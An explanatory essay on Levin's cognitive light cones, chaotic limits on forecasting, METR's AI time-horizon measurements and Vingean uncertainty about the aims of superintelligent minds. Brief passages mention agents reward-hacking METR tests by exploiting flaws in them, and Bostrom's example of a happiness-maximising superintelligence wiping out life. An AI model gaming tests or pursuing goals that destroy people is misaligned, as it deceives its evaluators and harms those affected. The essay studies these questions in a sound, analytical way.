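# Cognitive light cones and what humans can know about the aims of far more capable minds

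## What a cognitive light cone is

A cognitive light cone is the extent in space and time of the largest goal that an agent can represent and pursue. The biologist Michael Levin, of Tufts University, proposed the idea in 2019 to compare agents as different as cells, animals, people and machines on a single diagram. A tick has a tiny cone, a dog a larger one, and a human a much larger one. Levin sees no reason why the series should stop with humans, and he expects that other minds, including engineered ones, will eventually have larger cones. This raises the question of what a human could know about the aims of a mind that plans over far larger stretches of space and time.

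### Actions, outcomes and aims

Predicting such a mind could mean predicting its actions, their outcome, or its aims, and someone can know one of these without knowing the others. A patient about to have an appendix removed can be nearly sure of the outcome but cannot predict the surgeon's next movement. Nor can the patient tell from a successful operation whether the surgeon works for money, reputation or the good of the sick. A spectator at a marathon, by contrast, knows what nearly every runner wants but has little idea who will get it.

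A final goal, or aim, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. The two look alike from outside because an agent puts effort into both. Someone who watches a man save for thirty years can see that his goal spans thirty years, but can't see whether he ultimately wants the money, the house it will buy, or his father-in-law's approval.

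The mind in question is often a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains of interest. That term describes how well a system performs, while the cone describes how far its goals reach, and a system can be strong in one and limited in the other. A mason who spends his life on a cathedral that his great-grandchildren will finish has a very long-term goal and ordinary abilities. A machine might outperform every expert at tasks that take less than an hour without having any goal beyond that hour. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, also separate the two. They describe a self by the space of options in which it operates, the cone that bounds its goals there, and the processes by which it navigates that space with some degree of competence. In practice, ability and the reach of goals may well grow together. Pezzulo and Levin (2026),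 in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, hold that, as a first approximation, an agent with a more extended cone can solve harder problems more flexibly.

### The diagram

In the theory of relativity, no influence can travel faster than light. The past light cone of an event contains everything that could have affected it, and the future light cone contains everything it could still affect. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (2020) explains that an observer at the event can know at most what happened in the past cone, because a signal from anywhere else would have had to travel faster than light.

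*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) applies this picture to minds. The vertical axis is time, and the horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space. The agent is at the center, in the present. Past events it may remember are below it, future events it may anticipate are above it, and the places where it can take measurements and act are to either side. The cone is the outline around all of these. A tick senses and acts on what is immediately next to it, and has little memory and hardly any anticipation. A dog remembers a lot but plans very little, and according to Levin, nobody can get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans vary widely, but Levin credits the average human with a memory of about a hundred years, anticipation over decades, and plans that sometimes cover the whole planet.

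These outlines are sketches rather than measurements, as the differing limits given for a dog show. The limit of two weeks and several miles comes from the caption to Levin's diagram, while the main text of the same paper has "next month" and the adjacent town. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, puts the limit at two months and 100 miles. None of these passages cites an experiment on dogs. Levin's list of future work includes filling in the diagrams with behavioural data from real organisms, AI agents, tumours and single cancer cells.

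The analogy to physics is also loose. Light has one speed, so every observer's light cone opens at the same angle, whereas cognitive cones differ in size and shape from agent to agent. A physical light cone is narrowest at the present and widens into the past and future. In Levin's later version of the diagram, the cognitive cone is widest at the present and narrows in both directions, because older memories are less reliable and predictions are less accurate the further ahead they reach. Both kinds of cone have a boundary, and whoever is at the centre has no access to the region beyond it.

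### Goals as set points

A "goal", in the technical sense Levin takes from control theory, is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about and to restore when something disturbs it. The system compares its present state with a set point, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this feedback loop until the difference is gone. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. This sense of "goal" implies nothing about consciousness. For living things, Levin adds his own term, "stress", for the difference between their current conditions and the conditions that are best for life.

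On Levin's account, even a thermostat can have a goal, though many readers will feel that it has none. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), his general framework for comparing minds, Levin argues that whatever true goals are, they evolved from minimal versions, and that a simple self-correcting circuit is a good candidate for the smallest. Levin and Resnik add two conditions that keep the idea from applying to everything. A system must have persistence, meaning it keeps working toward the goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, meaning it can reach the goal from different starting points and can have its goal changed. These conditions include a thermostat but exclude a lump of granite.

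These conditions rest on a practical test. A system has a goal if treating it as having one helps an observer predict and control it. It doesn't help to suppose that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since ordinary thermodynamics already explains what the flask does. But Newton's laws alone are of little use for predicting the path of a live mouse at the top of a hill, so an observer needs some account of where the mouse is trying to go. Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency is fallible and that the goals an observer finds depend partly on the observer. This is a smaller problem when a biologist studies a flatworm than when the observer is the simpler of the two, as a dog is when it tries to work out what its owner is trying to do.

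Set points also explain how cones grow. A single cell regulates its own chemistry over a few thousandths of a millimetre, with memory and anticipation measured in minutes. Cells in a tissue can connect through gap junctions, channels that let electrical signals pass directly from one cell to the next. A cell deep inside the tissue then receives filtered information about distant events, and all the connected cells respond to the same data. Such a network can store a set point that no member could store alone. For example, an axolotl (a kind of salamander) that loses part of a leg regrows the missing part, wherever the cut was, and the growth stops when the leg is complete, even though no single cell can measure or represent the leg's length.

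In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells arranged around a channel. When experimenters gave the cells extra copies of their genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them made up the ring. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the same channel. The same anatomy was produced by a completely different molecular mechanism, as one would expect if that anatomy is a set point of the group. Levin interprets tadpoles that repair their own displaced faces in the same way. Pezzulo and Levin remark that such goals would seem grandiose and incomprehensible to the cells that carry them out. Each cell can still do its part because it only has to follow its own local set points under signals from its neighbours.

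Levin uses cancer as an example of a cone that shrinks. On his account, a cell turns cancerous when it loses the signals that tie it to the surrounding network. The cone shrinks in space because the cell stops working to maintain an organ or a whole body and maintains only what lies within its own surface. It then exploits the rest of the body as any organism exploits its environment. The cone also shrinks in time, from the decades over which tissues repair a body to a year or less, after which the tumour may have killed the host and itself. Levin insists that the cancer cell is no more selfish than its neighbours, but has a smaller self to look after.

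Levin cites experiments in which a change of voltage in one population of cells made normal pigment cells spread like a tumour in genetically normal tadpoles, and others in which the opposite change kept human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results support his prediction that communication between cells matters as well as damaged genes. They do not show that "a smaller goal" is the best description of what changed, because they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the cells have lost a signal that restrains growth. If Levin's description is right, though, changing how an agent's parts connect can greatly change the scale of its goals, even if the parts themselves stay the same.

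### Three wordings of the definition

Levin has defined the cone in different ways, and the differences matter for any claim that one agent's cone is larger than another's. In 2019 he described it as the boundary of the events that a system can "measure, model, and try to affect", so its size depended partly on how far the system could sense and act. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* explicitly excludes those ranges and uses distances on the diagram to show the size of the goals that a system can represent and work toward.

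Two imaginary cases show how the 2019 and 2022 wordings can give different results. Suppose an engineer connects a thermostat to a worldwide network of weather satellites so that it can prepare for a cold front a week ahead. Its measurements now cover the planet and its forecasts extend a week, so its cone might seem much larger on the 2019 wording. On the 2022 wording, its cone has grown very little, because it still regulates only the temperature of one room. In the second case, a woman spends her life recording a dying language so that people can speak it in five hundred years. She will never measure whether she succeeded, so the distant result lies outside her cone on a strict reading of the 2019 wording. It lies inside her cone on the 2022 wording, because she represents that result and works toward it.

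In the most recent version, from February 2026, Pezzulo and Levin call the drawing of the cone in space and time a useful approximation to something with many dimensions. They list the spatial range of control, the depth of memory and anticipation, the size and complexity of goals, the variety of means, the structure of the problems the agent faces, and the range of outcomes and other beings it takes into account. These dimensions need not increase together. A honey bee, for example, may pursue navigational goals across a large area but only over short periods.

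On this view, if one agent remembers more and another plans further ahead, neither has the larger cone until someone decides how much each dimension counts. An artificial system with an immense memory and a short planning horizon, for example, would exceed humans in one dimension and fall below them in another. The definition also seems unsettled. In the same month, Levin and Resnik described the cone as the region of spacetime in which states can prompt an agent to take corrective action, which is close to the 2022 wording. That older wording suits questions about aims best, because it concerns goals rather than the means of pursuing them.

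A cognitive light cone shows the size of an agent's goals but not their content. If one person works to preserve a forest for the next hundred years and another works to clear it and keep it cleared for as long, their cones have the same outline. The outline also does not distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. An agent whose only final goal was to keep a single room at twenty degrees forever would have a goal that was small in space. If it could plan well enough, it would also have reason to concern itself with the building, the power supply and eventually the climate. An observer who mapped the largest goal it pursued would then draw a cone the size of the Earth, even though the agent's final goal covered only the room.

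### What lies beyond the edge

Levin writes that the formalism sets no upper limit on the size of a cone, and that anything outside an agent's cone is "mentally inaccessible" to it. Both claims bear directly on minds larger than the human one.

A diagram with open axes can represent a cone of any size, but this doesn't show that anyone could build a mind with such a cone. Levin argues separately that cones larger than ours will appear, because evolution has enlarged cones in leaps before and it would be odd if today's human range were the maximum. This is a reasonable argument for larger cones, but it leaves open how much larger they will be.

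The claim about inaccessibility is partly true by definition. If a cone contains all the goals that an agent can represent and pursue, the agent cannot represent and pursue a goal outside it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* goes further and says that some classes of goals are "forever inaccessible to a given agent". This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the framework, which allow a cone's borders to shift within a single lifetime. For example, a child who cannot plan for retirement can become an adult who can. A goal would be inaccessible forever only to an agent whose cone could not grow to include it, and it takes evidence to determine whether that is true of a particular agent.

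The phrase "represent and pursue" combines two abilities that an observer may have to different degrees. Humans can describe the goal of rearranging a cluster of galaxies over the next billion years, for example, but they can't pursue it. So a goal may lie outside the human cone because it is too big for humans to act on, even though they could recognise it in another agent if they were told about it. Other goals may be impossible for any human to understand, however they are described. Knowing the size of another agent's cone is therefore not enough to tell whether humans could understand its goals.

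### Attempts to make the cone exact

Researchers in artificial life can exactly compute something similar to the cone for a very small system, the glider in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid while keeping its form. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) recounts how Randall Beer worked out the glider's "cognitive domain" in 2014. He took every possible state of the boundary of cells around the glider, grouped together the states that make the same difference to it, and collected these groups for every form the glider can take. The 2017 work extends the idea to other patterns that persist over time by collecting all the perceptions that occur while a pattern exists. Both versions cover only what the surroundings can do to the pattern and leave out goals.

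Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose that the mark of a cognitive system is how efficiently it searches a space of possible solutions, which one can measure in a single cell as well as in an animal. This measure of competence could show how good an agent is at reaching its goals, but not, by itself, how large those goals are.

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) ask what any system could find out about itself or another system. Their theorem concerns reference frames, the standards, such as a metre stick, that a system uses to turn raw signals into meaningful measurements. Any interesting frame has more working parts than the number of bits it can read, so it cannot count its own parts. Nor can a system measure what lies beyond the boundary between itself and another system.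 No system can therefore fully determine, by its own measurements, how its own frames or another system's frames behave.

They conclude from this that the environment is a better judge of a system's cone than the system itself. The theorem alone does not establish this, since it also denies the outside observer a complete account. Their further claim that a system can learn a model of itself only under supervision from its environment provides some support. The theorem excludes a complete model that its owner could verify, but it allows rough working models. This is mildly encouraging for humans who face a larger mind, because such a mind would have no perfect view of its own goals either, and an outsider's position has some advantages. But "the environment" in the theorem means everything outside the system, and a human observer is a small part of that.

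None of these proposals gives a procedure for determining the outline of an agent's cone from its behaviour. Levin and Resnik's description at least suggests an experiment in which researchers disturb something at a chosen distance, make sure the agent can learn of the disturbance, and see whether it tries to correct it. This looks feasible for a tick or a dog. But an agent whose goals extend over centuries might correct the disturbance long after the experimenters had died, or sensibly ignore it because it would not matter in the end.

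### What an agent can do and what it cares about

The most serious objection to the cone is that it merges ability with concern. The 2019 paper describes the cone's boundary both as the limit of what a system can measure and try to affect and as the limit of what it can possibly care about, but these are different limits. A healthy adult could organise her life around the state of the oceans in 2150, but most adults do not. Someone may also care deeply about people on the other side of the world whom he cannot help. Doctor and colleagues therefore draw two cones, one for the states an agent can physically reach and one for the states it cares about, and allow the second to extend beyond the first.

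Levin has a partial answer. On his account, an agent pursues a goal when it acts to achieve it, even if it fails or could never succeed. A political organisation can pursue a just society that it will never fully bring about. The goal therefore need not be within the agent's physical reach, but the agent must act on it, so the diagram leaves out any concern on which the agent never acts. The diagram also gives the same outline to an agent that pursues century-long goals and to one that could but does not.

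An agent that works steadily toward a goal a century away must be able to represent a century, so its concern is evidence of its ability. But an observer cannot infer that an agent lacks an ability because it has shown no concern that would require it. An agent that has shown interest only in the next hour may be unable to plan further, or it may be able to and have had no reason so far. Tests of its planning skill would distinguish these cases but would not reveal what it would plan for.

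## How far a light cone can reach, and where AI systems stand

A bacterium responds to the concentration of sugar around it, while a human buys sugar to bake a cake and may also work to keep world food prices stable over the coming century. Pezzulo and Levin use this comparison to show how far cones have grown during evolution. They describe the growth as a widening of what living things can predict and control. A mind with a far larger cone would have to predict and control still more, and physics limits how much it could.

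### What a large cone requires

An agent with large goals needs a long memory, skill at forecasting, and physical power. For example, a woman who wants to return a river to the course it had in 1800 needs maps from that time, some idea of what the water will do when a dam comes down, and the means to take the dam down. But none of these abilities alone makes a large cone. A national archive holds centuries of records but has no goals.

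Pezzulo and Levin cite the "good regulator" theorem from cybernetics, which holds that any system that adaptively controls its surroundings must have or embody a model of them. The model can be crude. A bacterium becomes more likely to turn in a random new direction when conditions worsen, and this is enough to bring it to richer water, but the river requires a much better model.

Each new means of action can make others possible. In Pezzulo and Levin's example, a cook who starts with flour, milk and heat can make little more than flat dough and warm milk. But the dough can become bread or noodles, the milk can become yoghurt, and the yoghurt can become a marinade. Each result can be used as an ingredient, so the number of possible dishes grows rapidly. A mind that invented tools quickly might extend its reach in the same way.

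Restoring the river may also take longer than the woman has left to live. A mortal agent can pursue a goal past its own death only by leaving behind something that keeps correcting deviations, such as an heir, an institution or a machine. Heirs may lose interest, but an artificial agent might avoid this difficulty by running for centuries or by copying itself, if the copies kept its goals.

Distance imposes another limit. No signal travels faster than light, so an agent that maintains something *d* light years away must wait at least 2*d* years between sending a correction and learning whether it worked. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an agent at one edge would wait about 200,000 years to learn whether a correction at the other edge had worked. An agent that controls things across very large distances therefore needs goals that last a very long time.

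### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small errors in an observer's knowledge of it grow exponentially. If an error doubles in a time T, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/T) after a time t. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

prediction horizon = T × log₂(tolerated error / initial error)

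How far ahead a forecast can reach grows only with the logarithm of its precision, so even a great improvement in precision adds little time. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day. A forecaster who measures the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely gains log₂(1,000), or about ten, doubling times, so she can forecast about ten days further ahead. Another ten days would require measurements 1,000 times more precise again. To forecast a year further ahead, she would have to improve her original measurements by a factor of about 10^110. For comparison, the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

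Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this reasoning to a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They report that after about ten days, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do. Thinking longer cannot recover information that the first measurement missed. The statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that humans have overlooked, but in some systems the statistics also change chaotically.

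A simplified game of pinball shows how quickly the errors grow. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. Two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance e apart will hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, they leave it in directions that differ by an angle of at least 2e/R. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × e apart, which is five times the original distance.

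If the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. A more precise launch would not help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position is fixed more precisely. Even without that limit, a launch 1,000 times more precise would add only about four predictable bounces.

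Heninger concludes that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, and that this limits how skilled any intelligence can be at the game.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger acknowledges that professional pinball players perform consistently well. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Heninger regards this as a way of working within the limit on prediction, while his critics regard it as proof that players can keep improving despite that limit.

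One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that the twelve-bounce figure has no bearing on how long a good player can keep scoring. On this view, fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it in place. The systems that hold it are not very intelligent, but they react before the errors grow. A rigid pendulum can even balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

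In the forum's discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter objects that steering works only while the agent keeps intervening, because a chaotic system soon stops doing what the agent wants after they lose contact. The commenter adds that other agents with faster feedback may cancel a small push before it has any lasting effect.

The critics have the stronger argument about goals. Heninger's calculation limits what anyone can forecast from a single measurement, but maintaining a set point does not require such a forecast. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees through winters that no meteorologist could have predicted. Chaos therefore does not prevent an agent from having goals that reach centuries ahead, but the agent must stay in contact with whatever it wants to control, or leave behind something that does. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*,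 a further reply to the pinball argument, adds that the limit on forecasting would protect humans from a more capable mind only if humans had already found most of the world's exploitable regularities. Nobody has shown that humans have found most of them.

Steering also makes some parts of the future easier for outsiders to predict. A visitor can forecast a living room's temperature next January much better than the temperature outside, but only if they know the thermostat's setting.

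### Present AI systems on the diagram

An AI agent today is typically a language model with software that gives it tools and some form of memory. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes such agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. These dimensions do not directly determine the size of an agent's cone, because an agent may pursue a very complicated goal that will be complete in ten minutes.

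The past half of the diagram is hard to draw for these systems. A language model has been trained on writing from many centuries, but its knowledge of ancient Rome, like a historian's, is not memory. Its memory of its own earlier actions depends largely on what the surrounding software stores. As for spatial reach, an agent with internet access can operate a computer on another continent within a second, but it cannot move a cup on the desk beside that computer unless someone has connected a robot.

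AI systems' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company complete research tasks without help 79% of the time when the task is monitoring a model's training, 35% when it is launching a training run, and 25% when it is writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The future half of a cone matters most, and a system can describe a distant goal without pursuing it. A language model can write a plan for keeping food prices stable until 2126 in less than a minute. For its cone to extend that far, it would have to keep working toward the goal and respond when prices moved. The best-known measurement of how AI systems handle long tasks does not measure how far a cone reaches.

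### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

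probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, k is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

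In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it was using, Time Horizon 1.1. Two months earlier, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why estimates in this range are so noisy. She wrote that the set contained few very long tasks, and that for most of these METR had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it. The best models could also solve nearly every task, which left METR few failures from which to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

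*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, describes a new task set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Cotra had described horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so growth has accelerated if both figures are right. The longer tasks extend the scale, but METR still relies on estimates of how long they would take a human.

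Some doublings of the time horizon also represent a larger gain in ability than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. A system's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

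The figures are far lower for ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. At those rates, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most, compared with about forty hours on METR's new tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI systems can do.

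The two measurements need not conflict, however. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. METR compares them to the work of a new employee who knows nothing about the project, and it expects horizons to vary enormously across kinds of work. Naam's objection is strongest against people who read the chart as a forecast for all work.

### The length of a task and the reach of a goal

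METR's horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR warns that it is not how long an agent can act on its own, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than humans. It is even less a measure of how far an agent's own goals reach, because a task that takes an afternoon, such as setting up a fund for unborn descendants, can serve a distant goal.

The tasks do provide some indirect evidence of goal persistence, an agent's tendency to hold on to a goal over time. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. An agent that completes such a task must have kept its goal through many steps. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, so an agent cannot get a long horizon by repeating short tasks.

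This is evidence of persistence within a single run, which METR ends at a fixed limit of time and computation. It cannot show that an agent would return to a goal after weeks of interruption, or keep it when offered an attractive alternative. Failures are hard to interpret, because the agent may have lost sight of the goal or lacked the skill to reach it. An agent may also persist in a goal other than the one it was given. METR's reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and an agent that does this may be persistently pursuing the score.

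Pezzulo and Levin argue that organisms have a kind of persistence that machines lack. Brains protect the goals on which survival depends, so these resist revision by new evidence more than ordinary beliefs do. An organism also has to maintain the body that pursues those goals. It sets its own goals from the start and can generate new ones when the old ones become unreachable, whereas AI systems receive their goals and data from outside. Pezzulo and Levin call organisms' flexibility and their ability to take on entirely new kinds of problems "largely unparalleled" in current AI. They recommend that engineers borrow from biology, for instance by building machines from active parts that assemble and rebuild themselves. Levin's laboratory receives research funding from a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI.

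One result from METR's update fits their argument. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Inventing a good test is closer to finding a new problem than to solving a given one. But this is only one kind of task, and models may succeed at it next year.

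Chosen and assigned goals are also harder to separate than they seem. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge still has the goal of holding it, and the source of a goal does not affect the size of a cone. Pezzulo and Levin themselves report that even simple sorting algorithms can show competence in pursuing goals that nobody wrote into them. So we can't conclude that AI systems have no other goals just because people assign them tasks. The evidence indicates that AI agents can pursue an assigned goal through work that would take a skilled human days, but nobody has shown that they maintain goals of their own over years.

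### States and companies

Some Dutch water boards date from the Middle Ages. They keep the water in reclaimed land at a set level. This is a goal in Levin's technical sense, and it has outlasted generations of engineers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that philosophers have long treated groups, from ant colonies to corporate boards, as possible agents. If a water board is an agent, it controls and remembers more than any of its members.

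It is less clear that the board's goals reach further. An engineer at the board can also want the land to stay dry for three hundred years and work toward that, but the board can keep correcting the water level after she has died. A long life also doesn't guarantee long-term goals, since a company founded a century ago may plan no further than its next quarterly results. Pezzulo and Levin stress that cones can shrink or break apart, and that groups can become rigid and fall into conflict as well as gain abilities. A state whose ministries work against one another may have several medium-sized cones rather than one enormous one.

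People predict some things about such agents well and others badly. An investor can be fairly sure that a company will seek profit next year without knowing what it will sell in thirty years. Most governments try to keep their territory, but few specialists foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union. These agents' stated aims are not always reliable either, since a company may announce one purpose and spend its money on another.

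When people do work out the aims of a state or company, they have help that they might not have with a larger artificial mind. States and companies consist of humans, who think at human speed and record many of their decisions in languages that outsiders can read. An employee can investigate her company's aims by reading its accounts or asking a director, but a cell in an axolotl's leg has no comparable way to find out about the leg.

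## Predicting what a stronger agent achieves but not what it does

In the 1960s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee that gains enormous intelligence from a link to a computer. He thought the important story was the sequel, about the first human to be enhanced in the same way. When he tried to write something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius but still has to think of the genius's plans. Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines a greater mind meets this problem, and that once such minds exist, humans will no longer be able to understand the world.

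Authors have some ways around Vinge's problem. A novelist can spend a month on a plan that her character forms in a second. If she plays chess badly, she can't invent a grandmaster's moves, but she can safely write that the grandmaster beat the village champion. So even when we can't predict what a greater mind will do, we can sometimes predict how things will turn out.

### Why a weaker player can't predict every move

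Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) makes the argument in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a short essay on AI theory, using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, she could make those moves herself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. She plays much worse than that, so she can't have this ability.

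The online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes games such as tic-tac-toe, which anyone who has learned the basic strategy plays perfectly. Even a superintelligence could only draw against them.

The rule is about predicting every move. Many moves are easy to guess. For example, if one player takes a queen, the other will usually recapture. A club player might guess most of a grandmaster's moves and still lose to her, since a few wrong guesses are enough to decide a game.

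A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person with enough time and paper could run Deep Blue's program by hand, since each step is simple, and so predict every move with certainty. But Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions per second. At one position per second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of search at that rate. The reader concludes that the principle holds only under a time limit. Arbital's own wording similarly requires that the human predict without the aid of a machine.

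With these provisos the argument is sound, but it applies only to what people can predict in their own heads in the time available. Someone with a copy of the program and a fast computer can find out its next move without understanding chess.

### Deep Blue and a player that draws lots

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but confident of the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. Humans can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will beat them.

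This is odd, because the result of a chess game follows entirely from the moves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent writes down how likely she thinks every legal move is. An imaginary second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In any given position, she therefore assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

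At the start of a game, White has twenty legal moves. If the human has no idea which one to expect, she gives each a probability of 5%, and her uncertainty is log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. That is slightly more than four yes-or-no answers would settle. Her uncertainty is the same whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing White.

Her uncertainty about the result depends on the gap in skill. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and if the gap between two players is D points, then:

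weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a gap of 800 rating points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.01. Ignoring draws, only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain about who will win. If each move were chosen from twenty equally likely options, a single move would carry about 4.3 bits of uncertainty, more than fifty times as much. Forty such moves would add up to about 173 bits of uncertainty about the course of the game, yet the winner would still be nearly certain.

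Gaps of this size occur in practice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, matched two versions of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The version that played without looking ahead won 27 of 3,200 games against an older network that searched through possible continuations before each move, which implies a gap of about 823 points.

Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ in what their surprising moves reveal. Suppose that Deep Blue offers its queen for nothing the human can see. Before the move, she thought there was a 1% chance that giving up the queen would win by force. If it does win, Deep Blue will almost certainly find it. If it doesn't, Deep Blue might play it by mistake once in 10,000 times. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sacrifice wins, now that Deep Blue has played it, is

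0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99

She should now expect to lose. She had forecast the sacrifice with a probability of about 1%, so RandomBlue would play it equally often, but regardless of whether it was a good move. When RandomBlue offers its queen, the chance that the sacrifice works is still 1%, so she can reasonably take it.

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, this is possible because nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. The rules determine which positions are winning, but the human doesn't know most of these facts, and a stronger player's surprising move is evidence about them. An observer with unlimited computing power would have no Vingean uncertainty, because she could trace every sequence of moves to its end.

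### What the inference needs

Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would win because they had written it to try to win. If someone had secretly changed its goal to losing as quickly as possible, it would have looked ahead just as well, but the forecast of a win would have been wrong. Even a precise estimate of Deep Blue's skill would not have helped a spectator who didn't know about the change to predict the result. This kind of forecast depends on already knowing the agent's goal and can't be used to discover it.

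Knowing an agent's instrumental goal can be enough to predict what it will achieve. A patient who knows that his surgeon intends to remove his appendix can forecast the result without knowing her final goals. But forecasts about the distant future depend much more on final goals, because an agent can drop an instrumental goal when it finds a better means to its final goal.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) quotes a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that applies the same reasoning to the whole future. Bostrom supposes that for each set of values a superintelligence might plausibly have, some state of the world would contain as much as possible of what it values. A sufficiently powerful agent would probably bring that state about, so predicting the future would mainly require finding out the agent's values. This may well be right, but the proposal doesn't explain how to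 find out those values, which is the hardest part.

Even when people know an agent's goal, they may be able to predict little of what they care about. In chess, a spectator cares mostly about the result. But *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) retells another of Bostrom's examples, in which a superintelligence whose task is to maximise happiness might destroy all life on Earth and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts instead. An observer could correctly predict that it would achieve its goal without foreseeing human extinction.

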